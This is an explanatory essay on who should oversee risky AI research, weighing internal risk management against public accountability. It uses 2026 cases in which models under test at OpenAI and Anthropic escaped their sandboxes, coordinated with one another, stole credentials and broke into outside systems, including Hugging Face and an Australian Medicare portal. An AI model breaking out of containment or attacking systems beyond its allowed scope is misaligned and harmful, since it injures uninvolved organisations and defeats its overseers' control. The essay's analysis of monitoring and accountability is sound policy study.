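# Who should answer for risky AI research: public accountability or internal risk management

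## What research risk is and what it means to govern it

Research risk is the chance that work on an artificial intelligence (AI) system harms people outside the project before, or apart from, any public release. For example, a model under test might break into someone's server, or a criminal might steal a copy of the model and use it to harm others. The work may take place at a developer (an organisation that trains advanced AI models), a university or a public research institute.

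AI law has mostly not addressed research risk. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (Kwon and Casper, 2026) points out that it inherited from product regulation the assumption that danger comes from outside use, so duties begin when the product reaches the market. Earlier decisions have largely stayed with the organisation's own managers, and the dispute is over whether they should stay there. Under private management, managers decide what risk is acceptable and owe no outsider an explanation. Institutional governance adds written rules, a named body that can stop work, records of that body's decisions and a duty to answer for them. Public accountability is a duty to explain decisions to a body that acts for the public and can question those decisions and impose consequences.

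### How research can harm outsiders

Carmakers crash-test a new car before they sell it, and toymakers check for parts a child could choke on. Testing just before sale suits these products because the main danger is to the customer. *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment*, a January 2025 essay from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, argues that powerful AI is different because merely possessing a model, or using it in-house, can endanger the public. METR wants developers to keep their pre-release tests, which it thinks prevent many harms, but it argues that these tests come too late to prevent harms that arise before release.

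An AI model can do damage while it is still being trained or tested. During training, developers already let it run code and use tools, and they reward it for success. They usually run it on isolated machines as a precaution, but if the isolation fails, it can harm outsiders. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes such a failure in July 2026, when models being tested at OpenAI broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data.

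The company then usually uses the finished model internally. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (Stix, Pistillo and colleagues, 2025) calls this internal deployment and defines it as making a system available exclusively to the organisation that developed it. *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (Delaney, Maheshwari and colleagues, 2026) also counts a released model as being in internal use when staff run it with extra capabilities, wider access or fewer filters than customers get. The period before release can be long. OpenAI had GPT-4 in-house for about six months before releasing it in 2023, and Anthropic's staff had Mythos Preview for at least six weeks before the company announced it in April 2026.

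A model used inside the company may also have far more access than one released to customers. A customer's chatbot cannot run code on the developer's servers, but Kwon and Casper describe internal research systems that might read the company's code, change it and start new training runs. Delaney and colleagues warn that such a model could misbehave on its own initiative or that an employee could abuse access to it. Either could lead to a large cyberattack, an unauthorised copy of the model, or sabotage of the company's AI research, which would affect outsiders only indirectly, through later models. Outsiders would have trouble noticing any of this because an internal model does not generate the user complaints, press coverage and academic tests that a released one does, and regulators learn what the company chooses to tell them.

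A model can be stolen even if nobody is using it. Its weights are the numbers that training produces, and anyone with a copy and enough computing power can run the model or retrain it to remove its protections. METR notes a difference between misuse and theft that bears on when oversight should start. A developer can end the risk of misuse by switching a model off, but ending a training run does not end the risk of theft, because the weights still exist. Delaney and colleagues caution that an unreleased model is probably no easier to steal than a released one, and possibly harder. Any special concern about theft before release therefore has to rest on unreleased models being more capable and on the public not knowing that they exist.

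Publishing research can cause harm by spreading knowledge, even if the model never leaves the laboratory. A paper on how to draw out a model's dangerous abilities, or remove its protections, can help attackers as well as other researchers. This may be the most important risk for universities, which seldom train the most advanced models but publish constantly. METR wants developers to disclose more, but says they need not announce a dangerous capability the day they find it, just as people who find a serious software flaw do not announce it immediately. METR also grants that secrecy about a model gives some protection. Publishing less can therefore lower one risk while depriving outsiders of the information they need to judge how a developer tests, uses and guards its models.

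### Reduced-safeguard models

Developers train public models to refuse many requests, such as those to write malicious software, and add filters as a second barrier. A reduced-safeguard model is a version that researchers run without some of these protections. The extreme case is the "helpful-only" model, which complies with every request, including harmful ones.

The main scientific reason to run a model without full safeguards is to measure what it can do. If a model declines to attack a practice server, the tester learns that it refuses that request, but not what it could do for someone who got round the refusal, or who stole the weights and trained the refusal away. OpenAI gave a similar reason for not switching on its products' full protections in the tests behind the July breach. It runs hacking evaluations to find out what its models can do and which safeguards the public versions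 need. Anthropic likewise reported hacking results for Claude Opus 4.8 running without safeguards. Delaney and colleagues cite a trial in which Anthropic gave people a helpful-only version of Mythos Preview for work on virology protocols and compared them with people who had an older model or none.

Kwon and Casper give a more mundane reason, which is that staff get more value from an unrestricted model in ordinary research and development. A measurement needs the safeguards off only for the length of a test, on isolated machines, whereas staff could find an unrestricted model useful indefinitely. In April 2025, Stix and colleagues called their account of weaker safeguards on internal systems speculative because outsiders had no view of those systems. OpenAI's account of August 2026 settles the question for one set of hacking tests at one developer. It is much harder for an outsider to establish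 how far the practice extends into everyday internal use.

### Accountability as a relation

People use "accountability" for almost any virtue in an institution. In 2007 the Dutch public-administration scholar Mark Bovens, in *Analysing and Assessing Accountability*, proposed a definition narrow enough to test. Accountability is a relation between an actor, which may be a person or an organisation, and a forum, such as a court, a parliament or an audit office. It has three parts:

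- The actor has an obligation to inform the forum about its conduct, and to explain and justify it.
- The forum can ask questions and pass judgement.
- The actor may face consequences.

By "may", Bovens means that consequences must be possible, not that they must be frequent. He counts informal consequences, such as a ruined reputation, as well as fines. The forum does not have to impose them itself. For example, an ombudsman with no power to punish can report to a parliament that has that power.

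Some familiar practices fail this test. A developer that publishes a safety report is being transparent, which Bovens treats only as a precondition of accountability, because no particular body has the job of questioning the report. A developer that consults the public before a project is inviting participation, but nobody judges it afterwards. *LAAF* (2026), an accountability framework for applications built on language models, adopts Bovens's relation and adds the standards of judgement as a separate element. This is a sensible addition for AI research, because a forum that can summon a developer has little to judge by if it has no agreed idea of what risk is acceptable.

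In *Accountability and Abuses of Power in World Politics*, Grant and Keohane (2005) use an American example to distinguish the power to stop something from accountability. The president's veto blocks a law before it takes effect, while Congress uses impeachment to judge conduct after the fact. Fear of being held accountable can restrain people in advance, but accountability cannot recover model weights once they are stolen. Institutional governance, as defined above, therefore includes a body that can stop work as well as a duty to explain it.

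It can also be hard to identify the actor. In a large organisation, many people contribute to a decision, and some leave before the results come in. Bovens calls this the problem of many hands. In a hacking test, one person may remove the safeguards, another set up the network, a third approve the schedule and a fourth read the alert. A forum can hold the whole organisation to account, or its head, or try to trace each person's share. Bovens thinks the last option is the fairest, though it is clearly the most work. *Who Can Say No?* (Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues, 2026) proposes recording responsibility in advance. Every consequential decision would have a named owner and a written record, made before anyone acts on it, of who objected and what they said.

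### One hacking test under six arrangements

Suppose a research lead at an AI developer wants to know whether a new, unreleased model can break into a company's network unaided. She plans to run a version with reduced safeguards for a week against practice targets on isolated machines.

| Arrangement | Who decides | Who hears of it | Who can stop it |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Manager's discretion | The research lead | Her team, and anyone else she chooses | She or her superiors |
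| Written policy | The research lead, within rules on isolation, monitoring and when to halt | The staff whom the policy names | She, her superiors, and any officer to whom the policy gives that power |
| Board oversight | Managers, within limits that the board has approved | The board, probably in summary and afterwards | The board, if it hears in time |
| Review committee | The committee, before work starts | Its members, through a written proposal | The committee, by refusing or withdrawing approval |
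| Outside assessor | The developer | The assessor, as far as its agreement gives access | The developer; the assessor can warn and perhaps publish |
| Regulator with powers | The developer, within the law; for some tests, the regulator | The regulator, through a notice or an application | The regulator, by order |

When the research lead has discretion, the person who wants the result also judges the danger, often in a hurry. The lead may still be careful, and may well know the model better than anybody. According to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026), on-call staff traced a security alert in June to agents under test and decided that the evaluation did not need to stop. A written policy, which developers usually call a safety framework, settles some of these questions before anyone is under pressure to finish, but the developer writes the policy and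 can change it.

A company's board is far removed from a one-week test. It can set limits and ask whether staff keep to them, but it needs information from someone other than the managers it is checking. Schuett's *Frontier AI developers need an internal audit function* (2023) explains that internal auditors provide this by examining the company's risk controls from inside and giving the board assurance about them. Schuett also warns that senior managers can capture the auditors, and that the benefits depend on auditors being able to recognise bad practices. Developers' published policies contain little about internal audit or board risk committees. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), seven of twelve companies scored zero for the involvement of internal audit, and only OpenAI and the South Korean company Naver scored above 25% for a board risk committee with explicit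 responsibility for AI safety. These scores rate documents, so a company's practice could be better than its score suggests.

The review committee has more control over the test than any other body inside the company, because the test cannot begin until its members agree. Stix and colleagues propose a similar arrangement for internal use, in which an Internal Deployment Team and an overseeing board would together supervise decisions and enforce the company's policies through technical monitoring and human review.

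In the table, greater independence does not come with greater power to stop a test. The committee can halt the test, though its members may all be employees, while the assessor works for a separate organisation and usually cannot halt anything. Rosenbacke and colleagues (three of whom build tools for reviewing decisions, an interest they disclose) compare the assessor unfavourably with a bank supervisor, whose pay the bank cannot cut off after a disagreement. The supervisor can also take a series of steps that everyone knows, from a question to a warning to an order, and can ultimately freeze a product. They acknowledge the model's limits. The Swiss supervisor used many of its broad powers over Credit Suisse but never the strongest, and the bank collapsed in 2023. They therefore demand that a developer show a power to stop a test that somebody has used or tried out, or admit that there is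 none.

Regulators with such powers already oversee other dangerous work before any product exists, when its risks are least understood. Kwon and Casper point to American nuclear inspectors, who work on site with live monitoring data, and to the Food and Drug Administration, which requires drug companies to submit trial protocols before testing starts.

### Institutional does not mean public

A developer could have a strict policy, an attentive board and a demanding review committee and still answer to nobody outside. Suppose the committee rejects the hacking test and the board backs the decision. The rules have worked, a record exists, and the research lead has had to justify herself. But whether the committee said yes or no, no minister, journalist or neighbouring company would know about the decision or have anyone to ask about it.

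Keohane's (2002) *Commentary on the Democratic Accountability of Non-Governmental Organizations* makes the same point about campaigning groups: effective internal accountability does not guarantee external accountability. Members can leave a group that displeases them, but they are usually privileged people in rich countries. Greenpeace first promoted a campaign against sealing that hurt the livelihoods of Arctic hunting communities, and those communities had no such hold over Greenpeace. Grant and Keohane later developed this point into a delegation model, in which power-holders answer to those who entrusted them with power, and a participation model, in which they answer to those their actions affect. The distinction explains why World Bank officials, who answer to member states, and the Bank's critics, who claim to speak for the people its policies affect, each think the other unaccountable.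 A developer's managers answer to directors, and the directors usually answer to investors. The people whose computers a test might reach entrusted no power to any of them, so if anyone is to represent those people, it has to be a public body.

Some bodies are hard to classify. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* credits Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust with providing some oversight from outside the board. Whether that is public accountability depends on whether anyone acting for the public can question the trustees and act on the answers. Public accountability can also exist where internal risk management is missing. A parliamentary committee may have full power to question the head of a university laboratory, but if the laboratory has no written rules and kept no records, the committee will have very little to ask her about.

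Keohane thought that too much accountability can keep an organisation from doing its job, but that the amount needed depends on the organisation's power. Accountability is real only where outsiders can penalise insiders, and a major multinational may be able to ignore sanctions that would cripple a small campaigning group. By that reasoning, an accountability requirement that constrains a university laboratory could be too weak to constrain the largest AI developers.

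## How AI research reached outsiders in 2026

Between April and July 2026, models that OpenAI and Anthropic were training or testing broke into computer systems belonging to other organisations. The victims, which included Hugging Face, a security company and an Australian government agency, had not agreed to take part in the research. The developers' own staff decided how to run the work, and most of the outsiders heard about it later. The order in which people noticed trouble, made decisions and notified others is some of the best evidence on whether managers can handle research risk unsupervised.

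### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July, models under test at OpenAI left their test environment and broke into other systems, including some of OpenAI's own. OpenAI acknowledged in August that an internal team had seen forbidden internet access in late May, and had also seen an agent (a model that works through a task using software tools) exchanging messages with other agents. On-call staff let the evaluation continue after an alert on 27 June.

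On 4 July the agents overloaded an internal service and it stopped working. OpenAI opened a security incident the next day, and responders found that an unauthorised user had gained control of the service. They took it offline, cancelled the agents' credentials and reported a flaw to the software's maker. However, according to OpenAI's technical report, the leaders responsible for the response did not know about the agents' message board or understand why it mattered. The hacking evaluations resumed on 7 July, and by the next day agents were on the internet again.

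This is a harmful case of Bovens's problem of many hands. Nobody who could have kept the tests switched off seems to have known everything staff had noticed since May.

The agents broke into Hugging Face between 11 and 13 July. Hugging Face's own security team detected and stopped them, and the company told the public on 16 July. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) said that an AI system had carried out the attack, but that the company did not know which model it used. Hugging Face had reported the attack to law enforcement, and it advised users to replace their access tokens. Bailey's *An OpenAI Model Escaped Its Sandbox and Broke Into Another Company* (2026), an article for the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, reports that many experts assumed a foreign government was responsible. On 17 July OpenAI contacted Hugging Face, but as a customer that wanted to know whether its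 own data were safe.

OpenAI's next alert, on 19 July, concerned activity on its own network. Responders began stopping the evaluation about five and a half hours later. On 20 July they found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had stored elsewhere, and contacted the company. Hugging Face had already replaced two of those credentials, and its investigators had found the name of an OpenAI server. The technical report dates OpenAI's notice to Hugging Face to 20 July and its public statement to 21 July, but the accompanying blog post can be read as dating both to 21 July.

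The agents had run code on 41 of Hugging Face's servers, downloaded four private code repositories and copied a few rows of a private dataset into a public one. Hugging Face found no tampering with the models and datasets it hosts for the public. OpenAI later reported that the agents had also used four accounts on four other services, plus a few more during other evaluations.

### What OpenAI disclosed and changed

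OpenAI headlined its first statement "OpenAI and Hugging Face partner to address security incident during model evaluation". Timnit Gebru, who founded the Distributed AI Research Institute, objected to the word "partner" because Hugging Face had been the victim. Combs (2026), in *Did OpenAI underplay or overstate 'unprecedented cyber incident'?*, quotes her calling the announcement "a masterclass in branding and marketing". Security researcher Marcus Hutchins told Straight Arrow, in *Publicity stunt or Mea Culpa?*, that the announcement was mainly public relations and secondarily an admission.

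Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, was friendlier, and OpenAI (2026) included his thanks in its statement. But four days later he asked OpenAI to release the details for others to study and to provide $100 million worth of computing power for cyber defence, according to IT Pro's *Hugging Face CEO calls for ‘radical transparency’ in wake of OpenAI attack*.

The statement did not say when OpenAI had first learned that its models were loose. On 27 July Bailey asked when that was, how long the agents had been outside, and whether they had reached anyone else. OpenAI answered most of these questions in its updates of 28 and 29 July and its 37-page report of 26 August. The report also revealed the warnings of May and June, which made the company look worse. OpenAI wrote in the report that some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response", and in the blog post of the same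 day that they "should" have.

By then OpenAI had stopped all work with the model mainly responsible and locked away its weights. It had also paused part of the training of its newest models, and its largest planned training run of that kind was still on hold at the end of August. OpenAI now requires automated monitoring of its more capable models' written reasoning whenever a training run or evaluation involves tools. Such monitors already covered most of its staff's use of coding agents, but nobody had switched them on for these evaluations. OpenAI estimates that its current monitors would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents broke into Hugging Face.

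When a severe alert arrives, OpenAI staff must now pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that it is a false alarm. OpenAI also promised clearer rules on when to escalate a concern, who can stop a run and who can approve a restart. Under the definitions used here, these steps move OpenAI from private management towards institutional governance, but they do not add public accountability. For example, the new rules will specify who at OpenAI coordinates notices to affected parties "where appropriate", and OpenAI will decide when a notice is appropriate.

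Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, noted that OpenAI had left the agents' instructions out of its August report, which was notably less technical than the one Hugging Face had published in July. For anyone judging OpenAI's management, a more serious gap is that the report gives the date of the restart but not who approved it or what that person knew. OpenAI said it was still reviewing how it had handled the early warnings.

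Another omission came to light in early September, when Reuters reported that OpenAI's agents had taken over a German wiki earlier in the year. OpenAI confirmed this only after the story appeared. According to Reuters' *OpenAI acknowledges 'wiki incident' and need for more transparency* (2026), it then conceded that such incidents called for more openness. Unnamed employees had told Reuters they had known for weeks and that executives had pressed them to keep quiet. Fortune (2026) reports that OpenAI denied that its lawyers had pressured staff, which leaves open whether executives did.

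### Anthropic's search of its own records

OpenAI's July statement prompted Anthropic to check its own hacking evaluations. Anthropic began the check on Thursday 23 July and stopped all such evaluations the same day after finding signs of trouble. By Friday it had identified three incidents, the earliest from April, in which a model had entered an outside organisation's systems. It sent notices on Monday 27 July and published *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) on Thursday 30 July.

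The search covered 141,006 test runs, and the incidents involved six of them. All six used test environments from Irregular, a company that helps Anthropic evaluate its models. Because of a misunderstanding between the two companies, the machines had internet access, although Anthropic had told the models they did not. In the most serious case, a model obtained credentials and got into a database holding several hundred rows of a company's real data. In another, software that a model had put online ran on 15 real systems within about an hour. One of these systems belonged to a security company, which Anthropic counts among the three organisations, but Anthropic does not say who owned the other 14.

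Anthropic reached two of the three organisations, and neither had noticed anything. This is the best evidence in any of these cases that a developer will look for harm and admit it without a complaint from the victim. Anthropic itself called the review proactive, but it began the review two days after a competitor's announcement, when the records of the April runs had been available for about three months. Anthropic accepts that checking the connections beforehand, monitoring the logs live or reading the records more thoroughly might have prevented the incidents or made them less likely.

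Anthropic also argued that its incidents were closer to an operational failure than to a failure of alignment, meaning the models' tendency to act as their developers intend. Its models had mostly believed they were inside a simulation. One kept attacking after recognising that its target was real, while the newest stopped. The distinction between operational and alignment failures matters for research on models, but it does little to excuse the managers, whose job includes checking a contractor's network. The company promised closer monitoring and stricter checks on its contractors, and said it would approach the repairs as if it alone were responsible.

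The law firm Lowenstein Sandler cautioned that two disclosures in nine days did not establish an industry pattern. Within weeks, according to Axios, Meta made a third, saying that its models had also hacked real systems during pre-release tests.

### The Medicare portal

In the Australian case, an OpenAI agent was researching medical spending without the usual safeguards of a public model. It tried and failed to get unpublished data from one government institute. Early on 19 June, Australian time, it then broke into a statistics portal for Medicare, the public health insurance scheme, and retrieved both public and non-public data. A company that reserves its strictest precautions for hacking tests would not have applied them to this research task.

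Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) uses government emails and text messages to reconstruct what happened after the breach. OpenAI's security team had recorded the breach by 12 August, after a review spanning "billions of agent evaluation and training runs". OpenAI published its long report on the Hugging Face incident on 26 August, but did not tell Australia about the Medicare breach until 10 September, when it emailed Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare, at an address meant for security tips from the public. The email described what the agent had done, said OpenAI had found no evidence of access to patient records or personal information, and offered a briefing.

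The government was also slow to respond. No one at Services Australia saw the email for almost 36 hours, until a daily check of the inbox. Staff confirmed the weakness in the portal on 15 September. The news reached the prime minister's office and the national cyber security coordinator nine days after the email. Meanwhile, officials worried that OpenAI might announce the breach before they were ready to.

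The prime minister, Anthony Albanese, made the breach public in late September. He said OpenAI had been far too slow to reveal it, according to *Australian prime minister says it took ‘way too long’* (Kobie, 2026). *OpenAI agent hacked Medicare, Albanese reveals* (SBS News, 2026) quotes him as saying that no personal information was believed to have been accessed "at this stage". *Breached! PM calls OpenAI hack of Medicare “unacceptable”* (Hollingworth, 2026) reported that the incident might have affected three other government systems.

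OpenAI apologised on 29 September, saying "We should have handled our response better" (AAP, *OpenAI apologises for Medicare hack, creates task force*, 2026). The company promised an Australian task force, and Albanese called it "constructive and open". His government still intended to pursue criminal charges if it could, but had not worked out who was legally responsible.

### How long outsiders waited

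| Case | Who was harmed | Who found out first | Delay before notice | Duty to notify |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Hugging Face, July | Hugging Face; holders of accounts on other services | Hugging Face found the break-in; evidence from both companies then pointed to OpenAI | Nine days from the break-in, but no more than a day once OpenAI made the connection | None under the AI laws of California, Illinois or New York, according to Bailey |
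| Anthropic's tests, from April | Three organisations, and possibly the owners of 14 other systems | Anthropic | About three months for the earliest incidents; three days after Anthropic had identified them all | Anthropic mentioned none |
| Medicare portal, June | Services Australia; no personal information believed taken | OpenAI | 83 days from the breach; at least 29 days after OpenAI recorded it | No dedicated rule for AI agents; the government was expected to introduce one |

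Each delay includes the time a developer takes to notice what its model did and the time it then takes to tell the victim. For Hugging Face and for Anthropic's victims, nearly all the delay came before the developer noticed. Better monitoring would have helped them far more than a legal duty to notify, which would have done little because a company cannot report what it has not noticed. In the Medicare case, OpenAI knew for at least four weeks before it sent an email, and a legal deadline could have shortened that wait.

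The law was least clear about OpenAI, which had caused the harm. Rules on data breaches generally bind whoever holds the data, so Hugging Face, the victim, promised to contact any affected customers and partners "as required". It is harder to say whether OpenAI had any comparable duty. Hutchins pointed out that hacking offences usually depend on someone having knowingly broken in, and OpenAI may never have intended to attack anyone. In Australia, the law firm Sparke Helmore looked to existing criminal and privacy law for answers.

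### Two readings of the same events

Critics of private management find OpenAI's own evidence on the Hugging Face break-in damning, because it shows that the company restarted its tests in July despite the earlier warnings. The public first heard of the break-in from the victim and of the wiki incident from journalists. OpenAI found a breach in Australia that nobody else had noticed, but took a month to send an email about it to a general inbox.

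Defenders of the companies can point out that, once it knew what had happened, OpenAI delayed its most advanced research at what it called significant cost and published a report that exposed its own mistakes. Anthropic told two organisations about intrusions they might never have discovered, and praised OpenAI, a direct competitor, for publishing. On this view, a company learns most when staff can describe their errors frankly. Anthropic said its review followed the engineering custom of the blameless post-mortem, which looks for the causes of a failure without blaming individuals.

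The evidence for repair is fairly good, but the evidence that outsiders can count on being told is much weaker. Anthropic might not have searched its records without OpenAI's announcement, and OpenAI had not yet linked its models to the intrusion at Hugging Face when Hugging Face disclosed it. If the first victim had been less skilled at detecting intruders, both companies might have taken much longer to look. Once developers knew what had happened, they took between a day and a month to disclose it, and in the wiki case OpenAI spoke only after the press had. Disclosure is likely to be this uneven when each company decides for itself when to speak.

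OpenAI had a published safety framework, an internal Safety Advisory Group and a board committee on safety and security, which complicates the critics' reading too. According to OpenAI, these bodies reviewed the investigation and the repairs, but on-call staff decided in June to let the evaluation run. The events therefore count against governance that does not reach the person reading the alert, as well as against managers' discretion. Public bodies did not perform especially well either, since the news took nine days to travel within the Australian government.

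A public body, however, produced the fullest record of a notice. Most of what is known about the Medicare delay comes from almost 100 pages of emails and messages, which a minister tabled in parliament on 23 November after a senator asked for them. In the United States, Alabama's attorney general subpoenaed OpenAI in August over the Hugging Face incident, and other states' attorneys general asked it to preserve documents. The investigation that METR and Redwood Research carried out at OpenAI's request covered only 7 to 13 July. OpenAI is still the main source on who knew what in May, June and the first days of July.

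## The case for public accountability

Supporters of public accountability make five main arguments, which concern who bears the harm, who agreed to the risk, who judges it, who can see it and who gains power from the research. The arguments are independent and call for different remedies. For example, someone who cares only about uncompensated harm might settle for a law that makes developers pay for the damage they do, but someone who fears companies gaining power in secret will want officials to know what a company is running before any damage occurs.

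### Who pays for the harm

After the Hugging Face break-in, *An Open Letter to Members of the United States Congress* (2026), from the consumer group Public Citizen and some forty other organisations, asked for an investigation and binding rules. The organisations argued that OpenAI had built the model, designed the test, set the objectives and controlled the safeguards. They wanted Congress to ensure that the risks of such work do not fall mainly on the public, other organisations or critical infrastructure.

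Economists call a cost that falls on outsiders an external cost, and it is a standard reason for regulation. NAIAC (2023), a committee that advised the US government on AI, applied the idea to the environmental costs of training large models. It also applies to research risk. Managers decide how much to spend on precautions mostly by counting the costs and benefits to their own company, but much of the harm from a failure would fall on other people. Even honest and careful managers will therefore tend to spend too little.

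Suppose a safeguard for a research programme costs $40 million and cuts the chance of a $10 billion harm from 2% to 0.5%. It reduces the expected harm by $150 million (1.5% of $10 billion), so society as a whole should want it. But a company that would bear only 10% of the harm gains only $15 million from the safeguard, so it declines to pay for it. The company would agree only if it bore more than about 27% of the harm ($40 million divided by $150 million).

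Liability and reputation can both raise the company's share. Senator Josh Hawley argued for liability at a Senate hearing in September 2026, saying "if you break it, you pay for it" (Liu, 2026, *Senate Hearing Weighs Threats From Unrestrained AI Agents After OpenAI Hack*). In the table, which extends the example, the company's share is the amount it can expect to lose if the harm happens, divided by $10 billion.

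| If the harm happens | Company's expected loss | Its share | Its gain from the safeguard | Does it buy? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The company bears a tenth, as above | $1 billion | 10% | $15 million | No |
| A court makes it pay half | $5 billion | 50% | $75 million | Yes |
| A court would make it pay half, but victims can trace the harm only one time in four | $1.25 billion | 12.5% | About $19 million | No |
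| It would pay for everything and lose $1 billion of business, but victims can trace the harm only one time in four | $2.75 billion | 27.5% | About $41 million | Yes, just |
| It owes everything but has only $2 billion | $2 billion | 20% | $30 million | No |

Courts and customers cannot punish a company for harm that nobody connects to it. The two organisations that Anthropic managed to reach in July had noticed nothing, so they could hardly have sued if Anthropic had kept quiet. A company's assets also limit the damages it can pay. The largest developers could probably pay $10 billion, but a small laboratory could not, and no company could pay for a pandemic.

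These averages don't show how rarely the harm occurs. Even without the safeguard, the company avoids it 98 times in 100. A manager who refuses to buy the safeguard saves $40 million and will almost always look prudent, and courts and customers will have few chances to correct her.

It is also unclear how much liability developers face now. Paul Ohm, a Georgetown law professor, told the Senate hearing that existing laws may offer some ways to hold them responsible. CNAS (2023), a security think tank, had earlier asked Congress to consider whether liability law could handle opaque and increasingly autonomous AI systems when there was no agreed standard of reasonable care for building them. A negligence case usually depends on whether the defendant took reasonable care. In 2024 the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on risks from advanced AI, proposed joint and several liability, under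 which a victim can recover the whole loss from any one of those responsible. A developer could then no longer reduce its share by blaming a contractor.

Defenders of private management can accept this arithmetic and still doubt the conclusion, because outsiders also receive many of the benefits of research. If the safeguard delays a useful discovery, its true cost may be far more than $40 million. Ellen Goodman, who started an accountability project at an agency of the US Commerce Department, allows for this in Technology Policy Institute's *AI Accountability Policy with Ellen P. Goodman*. She wants choices to have consequences when they benefit others as well as when they cause harm.

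A harder problem is that nobody knows the probabilities. If the true risk were a hundred times smaller, the safeguard would be worth $1.5 million, and a regulator who demanded it would waste most of the $40 million. The argument from cost gives good reason to expect too little precaution, but a public body cannot use it to determine how much to require.

### Who agreed to the risk

The argument from consent holds that anyone who exposes other people to a serious risk owes them a say, or at least a warning. Paying for the damage afterwards does not meet this obligation, just as a burglar who leaves enough money for a new lock has still entered the house without permission. Research on advanced models exposes people who have never dealt with the developer, so by this argument the developer owes them at least a warning, even if the research is worth the risk.

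Liu reports that Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology sued OpenAI in California on 29 September over the Hugging Face break-in. The group wants a court to bar the company and its agents from entering other people's systems without permission. It is not seeking damages. OpenAI calls the suit "completely without merit".

It is hard to see how a developer could get permission in advance from everyone a test might harm. A chemist can warn the people who will be in the room with a new substance, but a developer does not know whose server a model will reach if a test goes wrong. If every possible victim had a veto, there would be no tests. In practice, consent has to mean that elected representatives set the terms, or that developers tell victims promptly afterwards.

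J.B. Branch, who directs Public Citizen's work on federal AI governance, said in July that the group did not regard voluntary disclosure after the fact as a substitute for congressional oversight. Yet members of Congress have had trouble getting even an explanation. In August, 29 House Democrats wrote to OpenAI and 22 to Anthropic with questions about monitoring and safety procedures (Rozen, 2026, *US House Democrats press Anthropic, OpenAI about rogue AI agents*). Such letters cannot compel an answer. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, declined an invitation to the September hearing, according to Hawley, who chaired it. In Bovens's terms, Congress was a forum that could ask questions but had not yet obliged developers to answer them.

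The usual reply is that asking the public's permission would take too long. In May 2025, Senator Ted Cruz asked Altman how harmful a "heavy-handed prior approval" process would be to America's position in the AI race. Altman answered, "I think that would be disastrous" (Undark, 2025). Altman has an obvious interest in the matter, and the question invited that answer. Still, the worry is reasonable if each experiment would have to wait for official approval. It is a much weaker objection to a duty to notify victims, which need not delay any research.

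### Who judges the risk

One argument for public accountability concerns conflicts of interest. Nobody can be sure what a new model will do before it is tested, so whoever decides whether to go ahead has to rely on judgement. If their employer gains from going ahead, their judgement will tend to favour doing so, even if nobody lies. On this view, someone with less to gain should make the decision, or at least check it.

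In *AI Behind Closed Doors*, Stix and colleagues give reasons to expect more of this drift in internal work than in public products. Safeguards often make a model less useful, so staff have a reason to weaken them. A company also has less incentive to protect its reputation when it is the only user than when it sells to customers. And a company racing competitors will want to replace its research model as soon as a better one is ready, which leaves little time to examine the new one.

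Critics put little trust in promises that a company can drop. In March 2026, when Anthropic and the US Department of Defense were in a dispute over military uses of AI, the Federation of American Scientists' *What exactly does “all lawful use” of AI mean?* (2026) argued that company "red lines" are mainly signals without enforceable technical and contractual safeguards. Public Citizen makes a similar objection to the Open Secure AI Alliance, an industry initiative on AI security, arguing that a voluntary alliance cannot make anyone join or submit to independent evaluation.

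Managers can answer that they have more to lose from an accident than almost anyone except the victims, and that they understand the work better than an outsider would. OpenAI's decision to hold up its largest training run after July is some evidence that a company can put safety ahead of speed, although by then the break-in was public. Managers can also point out that everyone in this field has an interest of their own. University scientists want to publish, and officials want their country to stay ahead. Apollo Research, the organisation behind *AI Behind Closed Doors*, tests models for deceptive behaviour, so it could benefit from its own recommendation that developers have qualified experts do this testing.

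A conflict of interest is a reason to check a judgement, but it does not by itself make the judgement wrong. Only developers' record under self-regulation can show how far profit has distorted their decisions.

### Who can see the work

Internal use of an AI system draws none of the complaints, press coverage and academic tests that follow a release. A regulator who relies on these signals will therefore learn nothing until something goes badly wrong. Advocates of public accountability conclude that the law has to require reports or inspections instead.

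The case for public accountability appeals to people who agree on little else. *Under the Radar*, a July 2026 paper from the America First Policy Institute, a conservative think tank, estimates that the leading companies' best internal models were about two months ahead of the public ones early in the year. The institute complains that government policy fails to account for these unreleased models. In June the US government barred Anthropic from giving foreigners access to two models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5. The order named only those two, so foreign employees could have used a more capable successor, and the institute cites reports that one finished training later that month. The government also had no visibility into Safe Superintelligence, a developer that had never released anything.

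The institute proposes that the government extend its voluntary testing scheme to undisclosed models, require companies to give agencies access to them, or have companies report regularly, perhaps monthly, on what their best models can do. Each measure would apply once a model matched or beat the company's existing best, whether or not the company planned to release it. This trigger is sensible because a company could not avoid it by arguing that a model is unfinished. The institute's case is much weaker where it treats the number of Chinese nationals on developers' research staff as a danger, since nationality is poor evidence about any individual.

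Others want the reports to cover accidents. Mackenzie Arnold of LawAI, a legal research institute, called voluntary reports from AI companies insufficient and asked for mandatory incident reporting, powers to investigate serious incidents and more visibility into internal use. Delaney and colleagues argue for regular risk reports because AI is taking over more of the research and outsiders see little of how companies use their best models.

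Complaints are valuable partly because the company does not control them. A mandatory report contains only what the company has noticed and chosen to write down, and at Hugging Face the victim noticed what the developer had not. A developer could fairly reply that it sees its own internal work far better than any customer sees a product, because it can record everything a model does. Anthropic's search of its records found intrusions that the victims had missed.

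For that reason, Arnold's proposal for investigations matters at least as much as his proposal for reports. OpenAI did report the Hugging Face break-in to the European Commission's AI Office, according to LawAI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, but LawAI doubts that regulators can count on such reports. General claims about internal practice are just as hard for outsiders to check. The researchers Alan Chan and Sam Manning told Gioino (2026), in *We can't trust them completely*, that in many cases "internal safeguards have not been deployed". A regulator with no right to inspect could neither confirm nor refute that claim.

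### Who gains power

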